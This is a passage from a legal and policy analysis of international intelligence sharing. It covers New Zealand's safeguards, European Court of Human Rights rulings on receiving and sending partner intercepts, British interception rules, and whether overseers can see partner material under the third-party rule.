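Zerda tests the optimistic view against New Zealand's law and finds the protection "fairly robust". Under the Intelligence and Security Act 2017, a service needs a minister's authorisation to provide intelligence to anyone overseas. The minister must first be satisfied that the service will comply with New Zealand law and the human rights obligations it recognises. When a service assesses the risk of a proposed exchange, it considers the partner's general record, the specific dangers and whether conditions could reduce them. If a real risk of contributing significantly to a human rights breach remains, the service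 must refuse or refer the decision to the minister and notify the Inspector-General.

Zerda argues that this law works together with peer constraint, the pressure that partner services put on each other. A New Zealand service that has to reduce the risk of torture will make its partner promise not to torture anyone, and may ask to have an observer present. If enough countries have similar laws, their shared expectations could become a professional norm that influences even services with no such law. Zerda also points to the New Zealand services' culture of compliance. They carried out about 1,500 human rights risk assessments over three years. This shows that they use the procedure, but not how well they use it.

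Zerda describes two overseers with very different powers. The Inspector-General can examine operationally sensitive matters and, in a formal inquiry, summon witnesses to testify under oath. A 2024 review of the risk assessments confirmed that the office could inspect them. The third-party rule makes it unclear whether the office can also read what partners send, but Zerda thinks the services' own paperwork is enough to check their compliance. Zerda calls the parliamentary committee, which the prime minister chairs, "impotent". It may not inquire into operationally sensitive matters, and the heads of the services can refuse it sensitive information.

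Zerda acknowledges gaps in the law. If the United States wants to pass New Zealand's intelligence to a country that the minister has not authorised, the services can usually consent by themselves. They argue that the Americans are the ones providing the intelligence. Zerda thinks the minister should have to authorise that country too. A partner may also break a promise without anyone noticing, or get the same intelligence from a country that sets no conditions.

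Two other features of the system make the protection look weaker against circumvention than against torture. First, the minister's authorisation applies to intelligence that New Zealand provides, but its services receive far more than they share. More general duties and the policy statement cover what they receive, but these are mainly meant to avoid complicity in serious abuses. Second, the minister can give "approved party status" to partners with human rights conditions broadly comparable to New Zealand's, and the services then normally need no risk assessment. Close allies are the obvious candidates, and they are also the partners most likely to hold New Zealanders' intercepted messages.

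### When a partner's limits help

A partner's restraint protects someone only if the partner cares about the limit. In the earlier example, Lena is a protester from state A. If A's service sends her messages to B, it can attach conditions that reflect A's law, as the NSA did with Israel. But if B's service intercepts her messages and sends them to A, the law that protects her is A's. B's law treats her as a foreigner and gives B's service no reason to withhold the messages. A's service could ask B to leave A's citizens out of its reports, but it may prefer to receive that information.

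A deliberate swap of intelligence can comply with both countries' laws if neither regulates what its own service receives. Deeks cites, as evidence of peer constraint, the NSA's assurance that its joint operations comply with US law and with the laws that apply to its partners. That assurance doesn't rule out such swaps.

The partner also needs bargaining power. Deeks expects conditions to hold best when both states respect the rule of law and the service receiving help badly needs it and values its reputation with its partner. Britain had little power when the United States flew surveillance missions from a British base in Cyprus to locate Hezbollah militants. The British worried that the Americans were passing the information to Lebanese authorities who might mistreat the militants, and repeatedly demanded details of the flights, which the United States refused to provide.

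The CIA's secret prisons turned out differently, because the agency needed other countries' territory. Pressure from host governments or public revelations forced it to move its detainees out of every host country but one. By 2006 the CIA thought the programme might collapse, and the United States soon closed the sites. This is Deeks's best evidence that small states can restrain a superpower. However, the same governments had agreed to host the prisons, and public exposure also helped force the CIA out.

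### Recent limits on sharing with the United States

Events since 2025 show that allies will sometimes withhold intelligence even from the United States. American forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on such boats because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (Washington Examiner, 2025) reported that the British government declined to comment on intelligence matters and called the United States its closest security ally.

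The Atlantic Council later wrote that Canada had reportedly also stopped sharing intelligence on the boats. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025) describes a narrower step, in which Canada would keep working with the US Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes. Colombia's president publicly ordered the country's security forces to suspend communications with US security agencies while the attacks continued.

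The Dutch restrictions covered more than the boats. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, wrote to the US director of national intelligence that the heads of both Dutch services had said they were sharing less intelligence with the United States, including on Russia. One of the heads said the Dutch had to be alert to the politicisation of their intelligence and to human rights violations.

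These cases support Deeks's claim that legal worries can change what a service shares, even with its most powerful partner, but they do not show the partner changing its behaviour. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) reported that more than a month after the British suspension, the strikes were continuing and had killed 83 people. Britain's decision kept British officials from helping with attacks they considered unlawful, but it could have protected people on the boats only if the Americans had no other way to find them. None of the reported restrictions was meant to stop a service from receiving its own citizens' communications without a warrant.

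The United States also sets conditions on sharing, and these can serve interests that have little to do with anyone's rights. It briefly suspended intelligence support to Ukraine in March 2025. In October 2026 it reportedly threatened to end all sharing unless Ukraine stopped striking Russian oil refineries (The New Voice of Ukraine, *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries*, 2026). Ukrainian officials said some key intelligence appeared to have stopped (Livingstone, *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv*, 2026). A country at war that depends on American intelligence has little power to refuse such terms.

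It is unclear whether allies will gain influence over the United States. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) argues that the United States cannot form a global intelligence picture alone, which gives its partners some power, but calls their restrictions "not yet a sea change". Sweden and Japan are building new intelligence bodies that could make them less dependent on Washington, so they could more easily refuse American terms. But if the United States also came to rely on them less, it would have less reason to accept their conditions.

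## Whether national limits apply to data a partner collected

Critics and governments disagree about whether a country's interception rules apply to messages its intelligence services get from an ally. If they do, the services cannot avoid the rules by turning to that ally. British cases have tested the question, first in a domestic tribunal and then in the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Strasbourg court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain but none of the other Five Eyes members. Most of the argument was about Article 8 of the Convention, which allows a state to interfere with private life and correspondence only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary.

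### What the Liberty case brought into the open

Between June and December 2013, ten human rights organisations, including Liberty, Privacy International and Amnesty International, complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The tribunal hears complaints about British surveillance and can read the intelligence services' secret documents. The organisations challenged GCHQ's own bulk interception and also objected to British agencies receiving communications from two NSA programmes: PRISM, which collected them from internet companies, and Upstream, which took them from cables.

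The government would neither confirm nor deny holding any of the claimants' messages, so the parties argued the case on the assumption that the NSA had obtained the messages and passed them to GCHQ, which had stored, analysed and shared them. The tribunal had to decide whether the rules would have made this lawful.

Those rules were secret. In September 2014 the tribunal examined them in a closed hearing, over the claimants' objections, with a lawyer present to make the arguments the claimants would have made. It then invited the government to release a summary, and the government agreed.

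The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment in *Liberty and Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015) reproduces a summary of the limits on when an agency could ask a foreign government for unanalysed intercepted communications. Normally, a minister must already have issued a British warrant covering the target, and the agency must have needed foreign help because it could not get the messages under that warrant. Without a warrant, the agency could ask only if this was not a "deliberate circumvention" of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), the interception law of the time, and did not otherwise frustrate the law's purpose, for example because British interception was technically impossible. The Secretary of State, a senior government minister, had to decide personally on each request made without a warrant. According to the government, no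 agency had ever made one.

According to the summary, the agencies also had to apply the same internal rules to foreign intercepts as to British ones, whether or not they had asked for the material and whether or not the partner had already analysed it.

Suppose Lena, the protester in the earlier example, had lived in Britain. GCHQ would have needed a warrant covering her before it asked the NSA for her messages, unless the minister approved an exceptional request. If the NSA had sent them unasked, the handling rules would have governed how GCHQ stored, used and destroyed them, but GCHQ would not have needed anyone's approval to receive them.

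### Why the earlier arrangements were unlawful

In December 2014 the tribunal ruled that these arrangements complied with the Convention, apart from one gap. In February 2015 it ruled that they had not complied before the public knew about them. The Convention requires the state to have rules that limit officials' discretion and to give the public an adequate indication of what those rules are. The tribunal had read the secret rules and thought them adequate, but the services met the second requirement only when the tribunal printed the summary in its judgment.

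The government argued that people could have worked out the rules earlier, because a general principle of English law already stopped public bodies from frustrating the purpose of a statute. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had also stated in July 2013 that warrants were in place for PRISM material. The tribunal accepted Privacy International's replies that the general principle did not establish which warrant an agency needed, and that the committee had not explained whether a policy required the warrants or they just happened to exist.

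The remaining gap concerned requests made without a warrant. British law required a minister's approval before analysts searched GCHQ's own bulk material for a person in the British Islands, but no rule clearly required it for bulk material obtained through these requests. The government objected that no such request had ever been made and that one might never be. The tribunal replied that it was judging the system. The government then confirmed that the minister would have to approve any such search personally, and the tribunal published that assurance as well.

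Bernal notes in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others* that this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen years. It was a limited victory for the critics, because publishing the rules was enough to cure the breach. In June 2015 the tribunal also found that GCHQ had kept some of Amnesty International's emails for too long and had not followed its own procedure when it selected messages of the Legal Resources Centre, another claimant, for examination. Both findings concerned messages that GCHQ had intercepted itself. The tribunal made no finding in favour of the other eight organisations and, following its usual practice, did not reveal whether anyone had intercepted their messages.

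The litigation did not prove that Britain had used the NSA to avoid a warrant, but it did establish that the public had previously had no adequate way of knowing which British rules applied to the NSA's data. According to Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal*, the case relied almost entirely on documents from Snowden.

Amnesty International also argued that Britain had a duty to prevent the American interception, or at least not to acquiesce in it by accepting the results. The tribunal rejected this argument, holding that the Convention does not oblige a state to intervene with another state on someone's behalf.

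### Which acts count as the recipient's

The ten organisations took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which joined it to two others as *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, had to decide which parts of an intelligence exchange Britain was responsible for.

The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation that intervened in the case, argued that a state could be responsible for a partner's mass surveillance if the two cooperated in an organised way, or if the state contributed to the surveillance and knew or should have known that it violated human rights. The court held that Britain was not responsible for the NSA's interception, even if Britain had requested it. A receiving state could be responsible if the partner put its service at the receiving state's disposal to exercise that state's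 authority, if the receiving state directed or controlled the partner, or if it knowingly helped with an interception that would have been wrongful for both states. The applicants had not suggested that any of these conditions applied.

These exceptions might matter in closer partnerships. A service whose selectors run on a partner's collection system comes closer to directing the interception than one that occasionally sends a written request, but the court did not consider that arrangement.

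The receiving state's own interference with privacy begins when it requests the material and continues as it receives, stores, examines and uses it. The court reasoned that the Convention's protection "would be rendered nugatory" if states could avoid their obligations by asking a country outside the Convention to intercept messages or hand over messages it already held. It said the same of searching such a country's databases directly, although direct access was not at issue in the case.

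The court therefore required domestic law to provide for requests, with clear and detailed public rules on when the services may make them and effective guarantees against circumvention. The receiving state must apply the safeguards that the court had developed for a state's own interception when it examines, stores, passes on or destroys the material. An independent body must supervise the whole arrangement, including any direct access, and independent review must be possible afterwards.

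The court agreed with critics that states could use outsourcing to get around the Convention, and with governments that law can prevent this. But its test does not cover how the partner collected the material. A coalition of Dutch citizens and associations had argued that states should not obtain from abroad what they could not lawfully collect themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology and PEN American Center argued that the NSA's surveillance would fail the Convention's tests and that this tainted Britain's use of the results. The court adopted neither position. A European service can apparently use material collected by methods the Convention would forbid at home, as long as its own request and handling meet the court's standard.

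The court designed its test for requests to countries outside the Convention. A partner that is party to the Convention, such as Germany, has its own obligations under it when it intercepts and sends material.

### Chapter 12 of the British code

In January 2016, before the judgment, the government added the rules disclosed in the Liberty case as Chapter 12 of the public Interception of Communications Code of Practice, which both Houses of Parliament had to approve. The Grand Chamber decided by twelve votes to five that the regime for receiving foreign intelligence did not violate Article 8.

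The judges in the majority relied partly on the government's statement that no agency had ever requested intercepted material without a warrant. They inferred that every request so far had concerned someone whose surveillance a minister had already considered. This inference is reasonable for a person in Britain, because the minister had to approve either a warrant for that person or a specific change to the certificate that accompanied a bulk warrant.

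The inference is weaker for people abroad. An agency could request their messages under a bulk warrant if the warrant's certificate described a category of material that included those messages. Elsewhere in the same judgment, the court criticised these certificates as too imprecise to provide "any meaningful restriction". An agency could therefore truthfully say it had a warrant for every request, even if the warrant named nobody. According to a footnote in the code, the minister would already have approved requests for specific individuals. The court accepted this without explaining how such approval worked under a bulk warrant.

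The government's statement also covered only requests for unanalysed communications. It did not cover finished reports or material that the NSA sent unasked.

Chapter 12's conditions for requesting material could not apply to unsolicited intercepts, but its handling rules covered both requested intercepts and those the agencies "otherwise received" from a foreign government. British law therefore went further than the Strasbourg court, which ruled only on material that a state had requested. A network of European human rights institutions told the court that automated exchange makes it hard to tell solicited from unsolicited material, and if so, the distinction matters less.

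The court noticed that the handling rules applied only to material that "identifies itself as the product of an interception", whereas its own standard covers anything that could be such a product. It did not think that this weakness alone made the regime unlawful. Under the rules' wording, a report that paraphrased a phone call without mentioning interception could have fallen outside them. George Tenet reportedly suggested that allies leave out the raw intercept, which would produce this kind of report.

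### The case for approval before a request

Five judges voted against the majority on the receipt of intelligence from partners. Their objection starts from the court's unanimous finding in the same judgment that Britain's own bulk interception violated Article 8. A minister, not an independent body, had authorised the interception, and warrant applications had not identified the categories of selectors the agencies would use. The agencies had also lacked a system of prior internal approval for selectors linked to particular people. The applicants argued that the same faults affected sharing, since requests to partners normally rested on the same warrants.

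In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2021), Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak accepted that Britain was answerable only from the point when it asked a partner for data. They asked why protection should depend on whether a service intercepted messages itself or had a foreign service do it. They wrote that the court had just required independent approval before bulk interception, but that this requirement did not apply when the service asked a partner instead.

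The majority had seen no need to examine approval of requests separately, because requests followed the same approach as bulk interception and British law explicitly prohibited circumvention. Lemmens and colleagues replied that a rule against circumvention cannot by itself ensure that officials obey it. They wanted an independent body to approve each request in advance and check that it was necessary, proportionate and not a way around the law.

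The fifth dissenter, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, made a related complaint in a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The court required independent control when a state sends bulk material to a partner but, in the judge's reading, not when the state receives it. The judge thought receipt needed this safeguard more, because material from a country outside the Convention is more likely to come from surveillance that violates it. The majority did require independent supervision of receipt, so the criticism is accurate only for control in advance.

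The majority could have defended its position by arguing that a request for one person's messages is closer to targeted surveillance than to bulk interception. It did rely on a similar distinction for communications data, the information about who contacted whom and when, saying that British agencies did not request such data in bulk. But Chapter 12 allowed untargeted requests in exceptional circumstances with only a minister's approval. The dissenters have the stronger argument on this point, because even if a later inspection reveals an improper request, the service already has the messages.

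### The rules that replaced Chapter 12

Britain has since put part of the rule on requests into statute. Section 9 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars anyone in the United Kingdom from asking a foreign authority to intercept the communications of a person the requester believes to be in the British Islands, unless a targeted warrant is in place for that person. The warrant may authorise interception or the examination of messages already collected in bulk. Section 10 requires a different warrant for requests under formal mutual assistance agreements.

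The current *Interception of communications code of practice* explains that section 9 applies when the foreign authority would not otherwise have been carrying out the interception. If the NSA already holds a Londoner's messages, the relevant rules are the code's additional ones, which closely follow Chapter 12 and apply to British agencies that conduct bulk interception and ask for unanalysed communications. Such an agency needs either a targeted warrant for the Londoner, or a bulk warrant and a second warrant to examine the Londoner's messages.

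An agency can also still make a request without a warrant in exceptional circumstances. The Secretary of State still decides personally, and the agency must notify the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the independent overseer, as soon as reasonably practicable. An agency can no longer use this route for someone it believes to be in the British Islands.

These rules meet much of the dissenters' objection, because the 2016 Act also introduced judicial approval before interception. A judge will therefore have considered the warrant behind most requests, but not necessarily each foreigner covered by a bulk warrant. When there is no warrant, the independent overseer still learns of the request only after the minister has decided.

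As worded, neither section 9 nor the additional rules require a warrant if GCHQ asks the NSA for a finished report on a Londoner based on interception the NSA was already doing. Section 9 covers requests to carry out interception, and the additional rules cover unanalysed messages. GCHQ would still have to respect the Human Rights Act, and the handling rules would apply to any intercepted content identifiable as such from the material itself. But critics who describe a deliberate swap have this kind of exchange in mind, and the specific rules on requests do not clearly cover it.

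### What a state must do before it sends data

The Strasbourg court sets different conditions for sending material, since the sending state collected it. Under *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a state may pass on bulk intercept material only if it collected and stored the material in compliance with the Convention. Its law must state clearly when it may pass material on. It must also make sure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse, particularly secure storage and limits on onward transfer. Confidential material such as a journalist's notes needs stronger protection, and transfers must be subject to independent control.

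The rule does not require the recipient to offer protection comparable to the sender's, or the sender to obtain an assurance before every transfer. In the version of Lena's case where A's service sends her messages to B, A would have to check that B could keep them safe and would not pass them around freely. But A would not clearly have to make B follow the judge's order to delete irrelevant messages, so B might still search them two years later.

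The court accepted Britain's safeguards for sending material to foreign authorities. The code in force at the time required agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that those authorities had proper procedures and kept copying and disclosure to a minimum. Recipients could not pass the material to a third country without explicit agreement, and they had to return or destroy it when they no longer needed it.

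The court gave particular weight to oversight by the tribunal and by the Interception of Communications Commissioner, the overseer at the time. In 2016 the commissioner's inspectors had met representatives of GCHQ's Five Eyes partners, and GCHQ had demonstrated how the partners could search parts of its intercepted material from their own systems. The commissioner reported that access was tightly controlled and that foreign analysts had to complete the same legal training as GCHQ staff. This is evidence that an overseer in the supplying country can examine partners' direct access, although a demonstration does not show how partners use the system every day.

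The court had found that Britain's bulk interception violated the Convention, which should have counted against sending the results abroad. But when it assessed the transfers, it asked whether Britain had intercepted the material in accordance with *domestic* law. The condition that a state must have collected the material in compliance with the Convention therefore had no visible effect on the result.

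Sweden did worse in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided on the same day. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish foundation, challenged bulk interception by the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency. Its complaint about sharing concerned only what Sweden sent abroad, so the case does not add to the rules on receiving data from partners.

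The court accepted that no law could list every situation in which a service might need to warn or help a partner. But Swedish law was so general that the FRA could send intelligence whenever it thought this was in the national interest. No provision expressly required the agency to weigh the need for a transfer against its effect on privacy, so it could send a message that seriously compromised a person's privacy even if the message had no significant intelligence value. The FRA also had no binding duty to check whether the recipient offered a minimum level of protection.

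The Swedish government replied that it shared only with trusted partners and that both sides had an interest in keeping the information secret. The court found this insufficient. Keeping a person's messages from outsiders does not restrict what the partner itself does with them. The court cited the British duty to take reasonable steps as an example of what Swedish law lacked.

In an earlier ruling, a smaller panel of the court had thought Swedish supervision made up for these gaps. The Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, which oversees the FRA, had carried out 102 inspections over eight years and had reviewed the agency's international cooperation in 2014. The Grand Chamber disagreed. The inspectorate checks whether the FRA obeys the law, and because no law required the FRA to consider privacy before sending data, inspectors could hardly find it in breach for failing to do so.

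The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 by fifteen votes to two, according to its press release, *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). Besides the rules on sending, the court criticised the inspectorate, which gave complainants no reasons for its decisions and might have to review its own earlier supervision when handling a complaint. According to a separate opinion in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, no Swedish overseer had the power to check whether the FRA was using foreign cooperation to get around national law.

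Britain's current rules on sending intelligence abroad are less strict than the Strasbourg wording suggests. They require a minister to ensure that safeguards corresponding to the British ones will apply abroad, but only "to the extent (if any)" that the minister considers appropriate. The code allows for cases where agencies need to share with countries that lack such safeguards. The official who authorises the disclosure must then weigh the risk of sharing the material against the risk to national security of withholding it. The Grand Chamber judged the older rules, so it did not decide whether this balancing is enough. National courts can also set conditions, as Germany's Constitutional Court has done for transfers by the BND.

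### People abroad and systems on a state's soil

In a later case, Joshua Wieder and Claudio Guarnieri, two privacy and information security researchers who lived outside Britain, complained that British agencies had obtained their communications. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* reports that they challenged both Britain's bulk interception and its sharing arrangements with US agencies.

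In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 because of faults in British bulk interception that the Grand Chamber had already identified, so the ruling did not change the test for receiving a partner's data. The court did add new reasoning on territory, holding that an interference with the privacy of communications takes place where a service intercepts, searches, examines and uses them, even if the people concerned live elsewhere.

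For Lena, this could close part of the gap between the two states. If B is bound by the Convention and intercepts her messages on its own territory, she can rely on the Convention against B even though she lives in A. B's domestic law may still protect foreigners less than citizens. The ruling does not help her if B is the United States, which is not bound by the Convention.

The same reasoning may apply when a European state lets a partner run interception equipment on its territory. The interception takes place there, which is a reason to hold the host state responsible even if the partner chooses every search term. But Wieder and Guarnieri's case involved Britain's own agencies, so a court would still have to decide how far a host is responsible for equipment that a foreign service controls.

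The table sets out how far the Strasbourg rulings and the current British rules on foreign intercepts cover each form of exchange.

| Form of exchange | Strasbourg rulings | Current British rules |
|---|---|---|
| Solicited material | Covered from the request onward. Requires public rules, safeguards for handling and independent supervision, but not independent approval in advance. | Requests for unanalysed messages normally need a warrant. A minister can approve exceptions, but not for someone believed to be in the British Islands. |
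| Unsolicited material | Not decided. | Same handling rules as for British intercepts if the material identifies itself as intercepted. No approval needed to receive it. |
| Direct access to a partner's data | Named as a possible means of circumvention. Requires independent supervision, but the court has not applied the test to a real case. | No separate rule in the code's provisions on foreign intercepts. |
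| Sending | Covered. Requires clear law, checks on the recipient's safeguards and independent control. | A minister decides how far corresponding safeguards must apply abroad. |
| Hosted systems | No direct ruling. The 2023 judgment suggests that the host may be answerable for interception on its territory. | No separate rule in the code's provisions on foreign intercepts. |

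## Whether overseers may see partner material and work together across borders

Rules on requests to partners, like those in the British code, protect people only if somebody outside the service can check that officials follow them. The service may refuse to show an overseer its partner files, and even an overseer who can read them sees only one side of each exchange.

### How a rule between services reaches overseers

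Services agreed on the third-party rule to control what they do with each other's intelligence. Its effect on oversight depends on whether an overseer counts as part of the receiving state's intelligence system or as an outsider.

In the earlier example, B's service intercepted the messages of Lena, a protester from state A. An inspector in A wants to know whether A's service asked for them. If the inspector counts as an insider, A's service can hand over B's reports. It has to ask B's service first if the inspector counts as a third party, and B's service can refuse. B's service can also refuse under the rule's restriction on new uses, because it sent the reports to help with an investigation, and checking whether A's service broke the law is a different purpose.

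B's service would then decide whether A's inspector may examine A's service. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner warned in 2015 against such an "effective veto by foreign bodies" and recommended that overseers have access to all relevant information a service holds, including information from abroad. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, the EU rights agency's survey, repeats the recommendation and adds that services use the rule to keep overseers from seeing any information on international cooperation. A service that wants to avoid a review can therefore cite its partner's restrictions, even though the partner may not know about the request.

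Some national laws do not mention oversight of international cooperation. According to the EU agency, some states take this omission to mean that overseers have the same powers over international cooperation as over domestic work. Others consider the omission together with the third-party rule and conclude that overseers are excluded from international cooperation.

The reasons for the rule don't clearly justify excluding overseers. According to the EU agency's chapter *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*, the rule protects sources, builds trust and stops the same report from circulating until it seems to confirm itself. If a tip reaches a service by two routes, its analysts may think that two sources agree. Inspectors don't write intelligence reports, so they cannot cause this mistake. They could endanger a source or damage trust by leaking, but a state can reduce that risk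 with vetting, secure rooms and criminal penalties, as it does for the service's own staff. The argument for exclusion is stronger when the overseers are politicians, who may have reasons to publicise the files.

### Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden

The EU agency found that Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden did not regard their expert oversight bodies as third parties. It describes a kind of mutual accommodation in which overseers accept that services must exchange information regularly because of terrorism, and in return get full access to what they need to do their job.

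Belgium's Standing Committee I, which reviews the country's intelligence services, approved of international exchanges about foreign terrorist fighters when the defence ministry asked for its opinion, but insisted that its control over such cooperation remained real. It also criticised the directives the Belgian services worked under, which had no clear criteria for starting to cooperate with a foreign service or sending it data. The directives did not define what the partner could do with the data, or strengthen the safeguards when the data went to a country with weaker protection. Belgium's National Security Council adopted a directive on the matter in 2016.

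In the Netherlands, the CTIVD has published details of the assessments the services must make before they start working with a partner. This kind of access allowed it to discover that the AIVD had exchanged unevaluated data without authorisation.

Access isn't enough if overseers have no rules to enforce. Swedish inspectors could read the FRA's files, but the European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that the law didn't require the agency to consider privacy before sending material abroad.

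Few EU states gave anyone outside the government the power to review agreements between services. The EU agency names Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands among those that did. It expects full access for overseers to also improve cooperation between services, because good oversight makes a service more effective and its intelligence more trustworthy. A partner worried about its sources may disagree, but the three countries show that a service can open its partner files to an overseer and still have partners.

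### What Germany's court decided in 2016

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled twice on the third-party rule. The first dispute began in March 2014, when the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up a committee of inquiry into the NSA. Journalists had reported that joint surveillance by the NSA and Germany's BND affected EU offices and Germans whom the constitution protected. The committee asked for the selector lists that the NSA had given the BND. The government provided other evidence but withheld the lists because the United States had not agreed to their release. Two opposition parties, Die Linke and the Greens, sued the government.

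They lost, for reasons set out in the Federal Constitutional Court's *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016). The court accepted that the committee's right to take evidence covered the lists, and held that Germany's obligations to another state could not by themselves limit this right because they did not rank as constitutional law. But the constitution also obliges the state to protect people's lives. The intelligence services need foreign help to do so, and foreign services help only if they can rely on confidentiality. The court therefore weighed parliament's interest in the lists against the government's ability to protect the country, and decided for the government.

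The United States had objected under both parts of the third-party rule. It told Germany that the committee was an external observer and that giving it the lists fell outside the purpose for which the NSA had supplied them. The German government predicted serious harm to cooperation, and the United States had already taken some steps and announced further consequences if the committee got the lists. The court reviewed this prediction only lightly, because the constitution gives the government wide discretion in foreign affairs. It thought that even a temporary loss of intelligence would leave an intolerable gap in security.

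The court also considered how much the committee already knew. The government had described the focus of the cooperation, the kinds of selectors involved, how the BND filtered them and how many it had rejected. At the government's suggestion, the committee had appointed an expert to read the lists. The expert reported what kinds of targets the rejected selectors concerned, including EU institutions and members of European governments. The court did not think this satisfied the committee's right to the lists, but concluded that the cooperation had not escaped parliamentary control altogether. It considered the names of the targets a matter of general political interest rather than something the committee needed for its work.

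That last point is questionable, because the committee wanted to find out what the BND knew about NSA spying on German targets, and the names are the most direct evidence of that. The number of rejected selectors shows how many the filter caught, but not what it let through. An expert can look for selectors that should have been rejected, but the committee then has to rely on that one person's judgement.

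The G 10 Commission, which approves some of the BND's surveillance, had also asked the court for the list. Associated Press' *Top German court rejects lawmakers' request for NSA targets* (2016) reported that the court ruled against it for technical reasons. The court therefore did not decide whether a specialised overseer working in secret had a better claim to see the list than a committee of politicians.

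### The 2020 ruling and its demands

The Federal Constitutional Court answered this question four years later in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), which concerned the BND's surveillance of telecommunications abroad. The court reasoned that people under surveillance almost never learn that the BND has read their messages, so they can hardly ever sue. Independent oversight has to make up for this, and it cannot do so if the BND can withhold whatever came from a partner.

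Germany's independent committee was already formally allowed to check the BND's transfers of foreigners' data, but its former chair and the federal data protection commissioner both said the third-party rule limited their reviews in practice.

The court required two kinds of oversight. A body resembling a court must make binding decisions on the main steps of surveillance, including certain transfers to foreign services and arrangements for sharing traffic data automatically. A second body must be able to spot-check the entire process, including the filters, on its own initiative. Both must have access to the BND's premises, all documents and information about its software. The BND must record each step well enough for them to review it.

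The court then described the third-party rule as an administrative practice that rests on agreements between services and has no legal force of its own. Whether an overseer counts as a third party depends on how the state has designed the body and on what the services have agreed, rather than on a general definition. A government can influence both the design and the agreements.

Germany therefore had to create overseers that were independent, bound to strict secrecy and separate from parliament and its political channels. It also had to change its agreements so that foreign services would no longer treat these bodies as third parties, and ensure that the BND could not block a review by citing the third-party rule. Germany's existing promises remained binding, however, so the ruling did not clearly give overseers access to material that the BND had received on the old terms.

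The two decisions are compatible because they concern different readers. In 2016 the court refused to give the lists to politicians conducting a public inquiry, while in 2020 it demanded access for legal experts who work in secret. The court allowed the law to restrict what the new overseers tell parliament, although they must be able to raise their criticisms there in abstract terms. This limits democratic accountability, because elected politicians may not read an ally's selectors and the overseers who can read them may not tell voters what is on the list.

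Germany also cannot rewrite its agreements alone. If an ally refused to accept the new overseers, the BND would have to do without some of that ally's material or break the law. The Federal Constitutional Court thought this could be avoided, because overseers in other countries already had full access to the documents they needed. It cited Britain as an example.

### Full access in Britain

The German court said that Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has unlimited rights to information, citing the commissioner's annual report for 2017. It also cited the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's rights to information. GCHQ is one of the NSA's closest partners, so the British example suggests that letting an overseer see partner material is not enough to end American cooperation.

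British politicians have weaker rights to see partner material. The EU agency found that most parliamentary committees in Europe had no access to classified information from foreign services, and that the law explicitly denied them access in countries including Spain, France and the United Kingdom. Germany's parliamentary oversight panel acknowledged the same restriction and asked for a change in the law.

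Britain has settled whether overseers may see partner material, but not all of the Five Eyes have. Zerda found that the right of New Zealand's Inspector-General to read what partners send remains unclear.

### Why full access at home stops at the border

The British commissioner can read what the NSA sent to GCHQ, but has no right to inspect the NSA's own records.

In their joint statement, the EOS Committee's *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), the five European oversight bodies that warned of an "oversight gap" reported that each had investigated its own services' exchanges about foreign terrorist fighters. None had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another oversight body.

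The overseers sometimes all knew about the same agreement between their services, but secrecy prevented them from discussing its contents with each other. They also found that one country might treat information as confidential even though another had published it. As a result, an overseer could say very little about whether anybody was effectively checking the other side of an exchange.

This makes it hard to judge whether a transfer was proportionate, meaning that its purpose justified the intrusion on someone's rights. Proportionality depends partly on how well the receiving service will protect the data, and that service may not be open about its rules. When data goes to a large group of services, the overseer has to assess how well each member will protect it, and the test becomes more abstract.

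Some overseers are allowed to review only data about their own country's citizens or residents. Suppose intelligence services in countries A and B exchange information on a citizen of country C who lives there. If the overseers in A and B both have this restriction, nobody in either country reviews the exchange. C's overseer has no access to either service and may never learn of the exchange.

The five overseers wrote that national limits create no gap if oversight on each side of the border is complete and effective. This is true for a simple exchange, where one overseer checks whether a service could lawfully send a message and the other checks whether its partner could lawfully use it. It is less convincing when services divide an operation, as A, B and C did when they mapped Lena's contacts. Each overseer's review was complete, but someone would still have had to combine the findings.

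Joseph Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, shared the concern. He told the Human Rights Council that existing laws sometimes prevented the authorities in two states from even consulting each other, according to Scoop's *States must bridge privacy gap in intelligence sharing* (2019). Britain's commissioner was not among the five signatories but welcomed their statement in *Strengthening oversight* (2018), published by the commissioner's office, IPCO, and offered to contribute. In its annual report for 2018, IPCO said it hoped closer cooperation would lead to a collective approach to human rights standards and safeguards for personal information.

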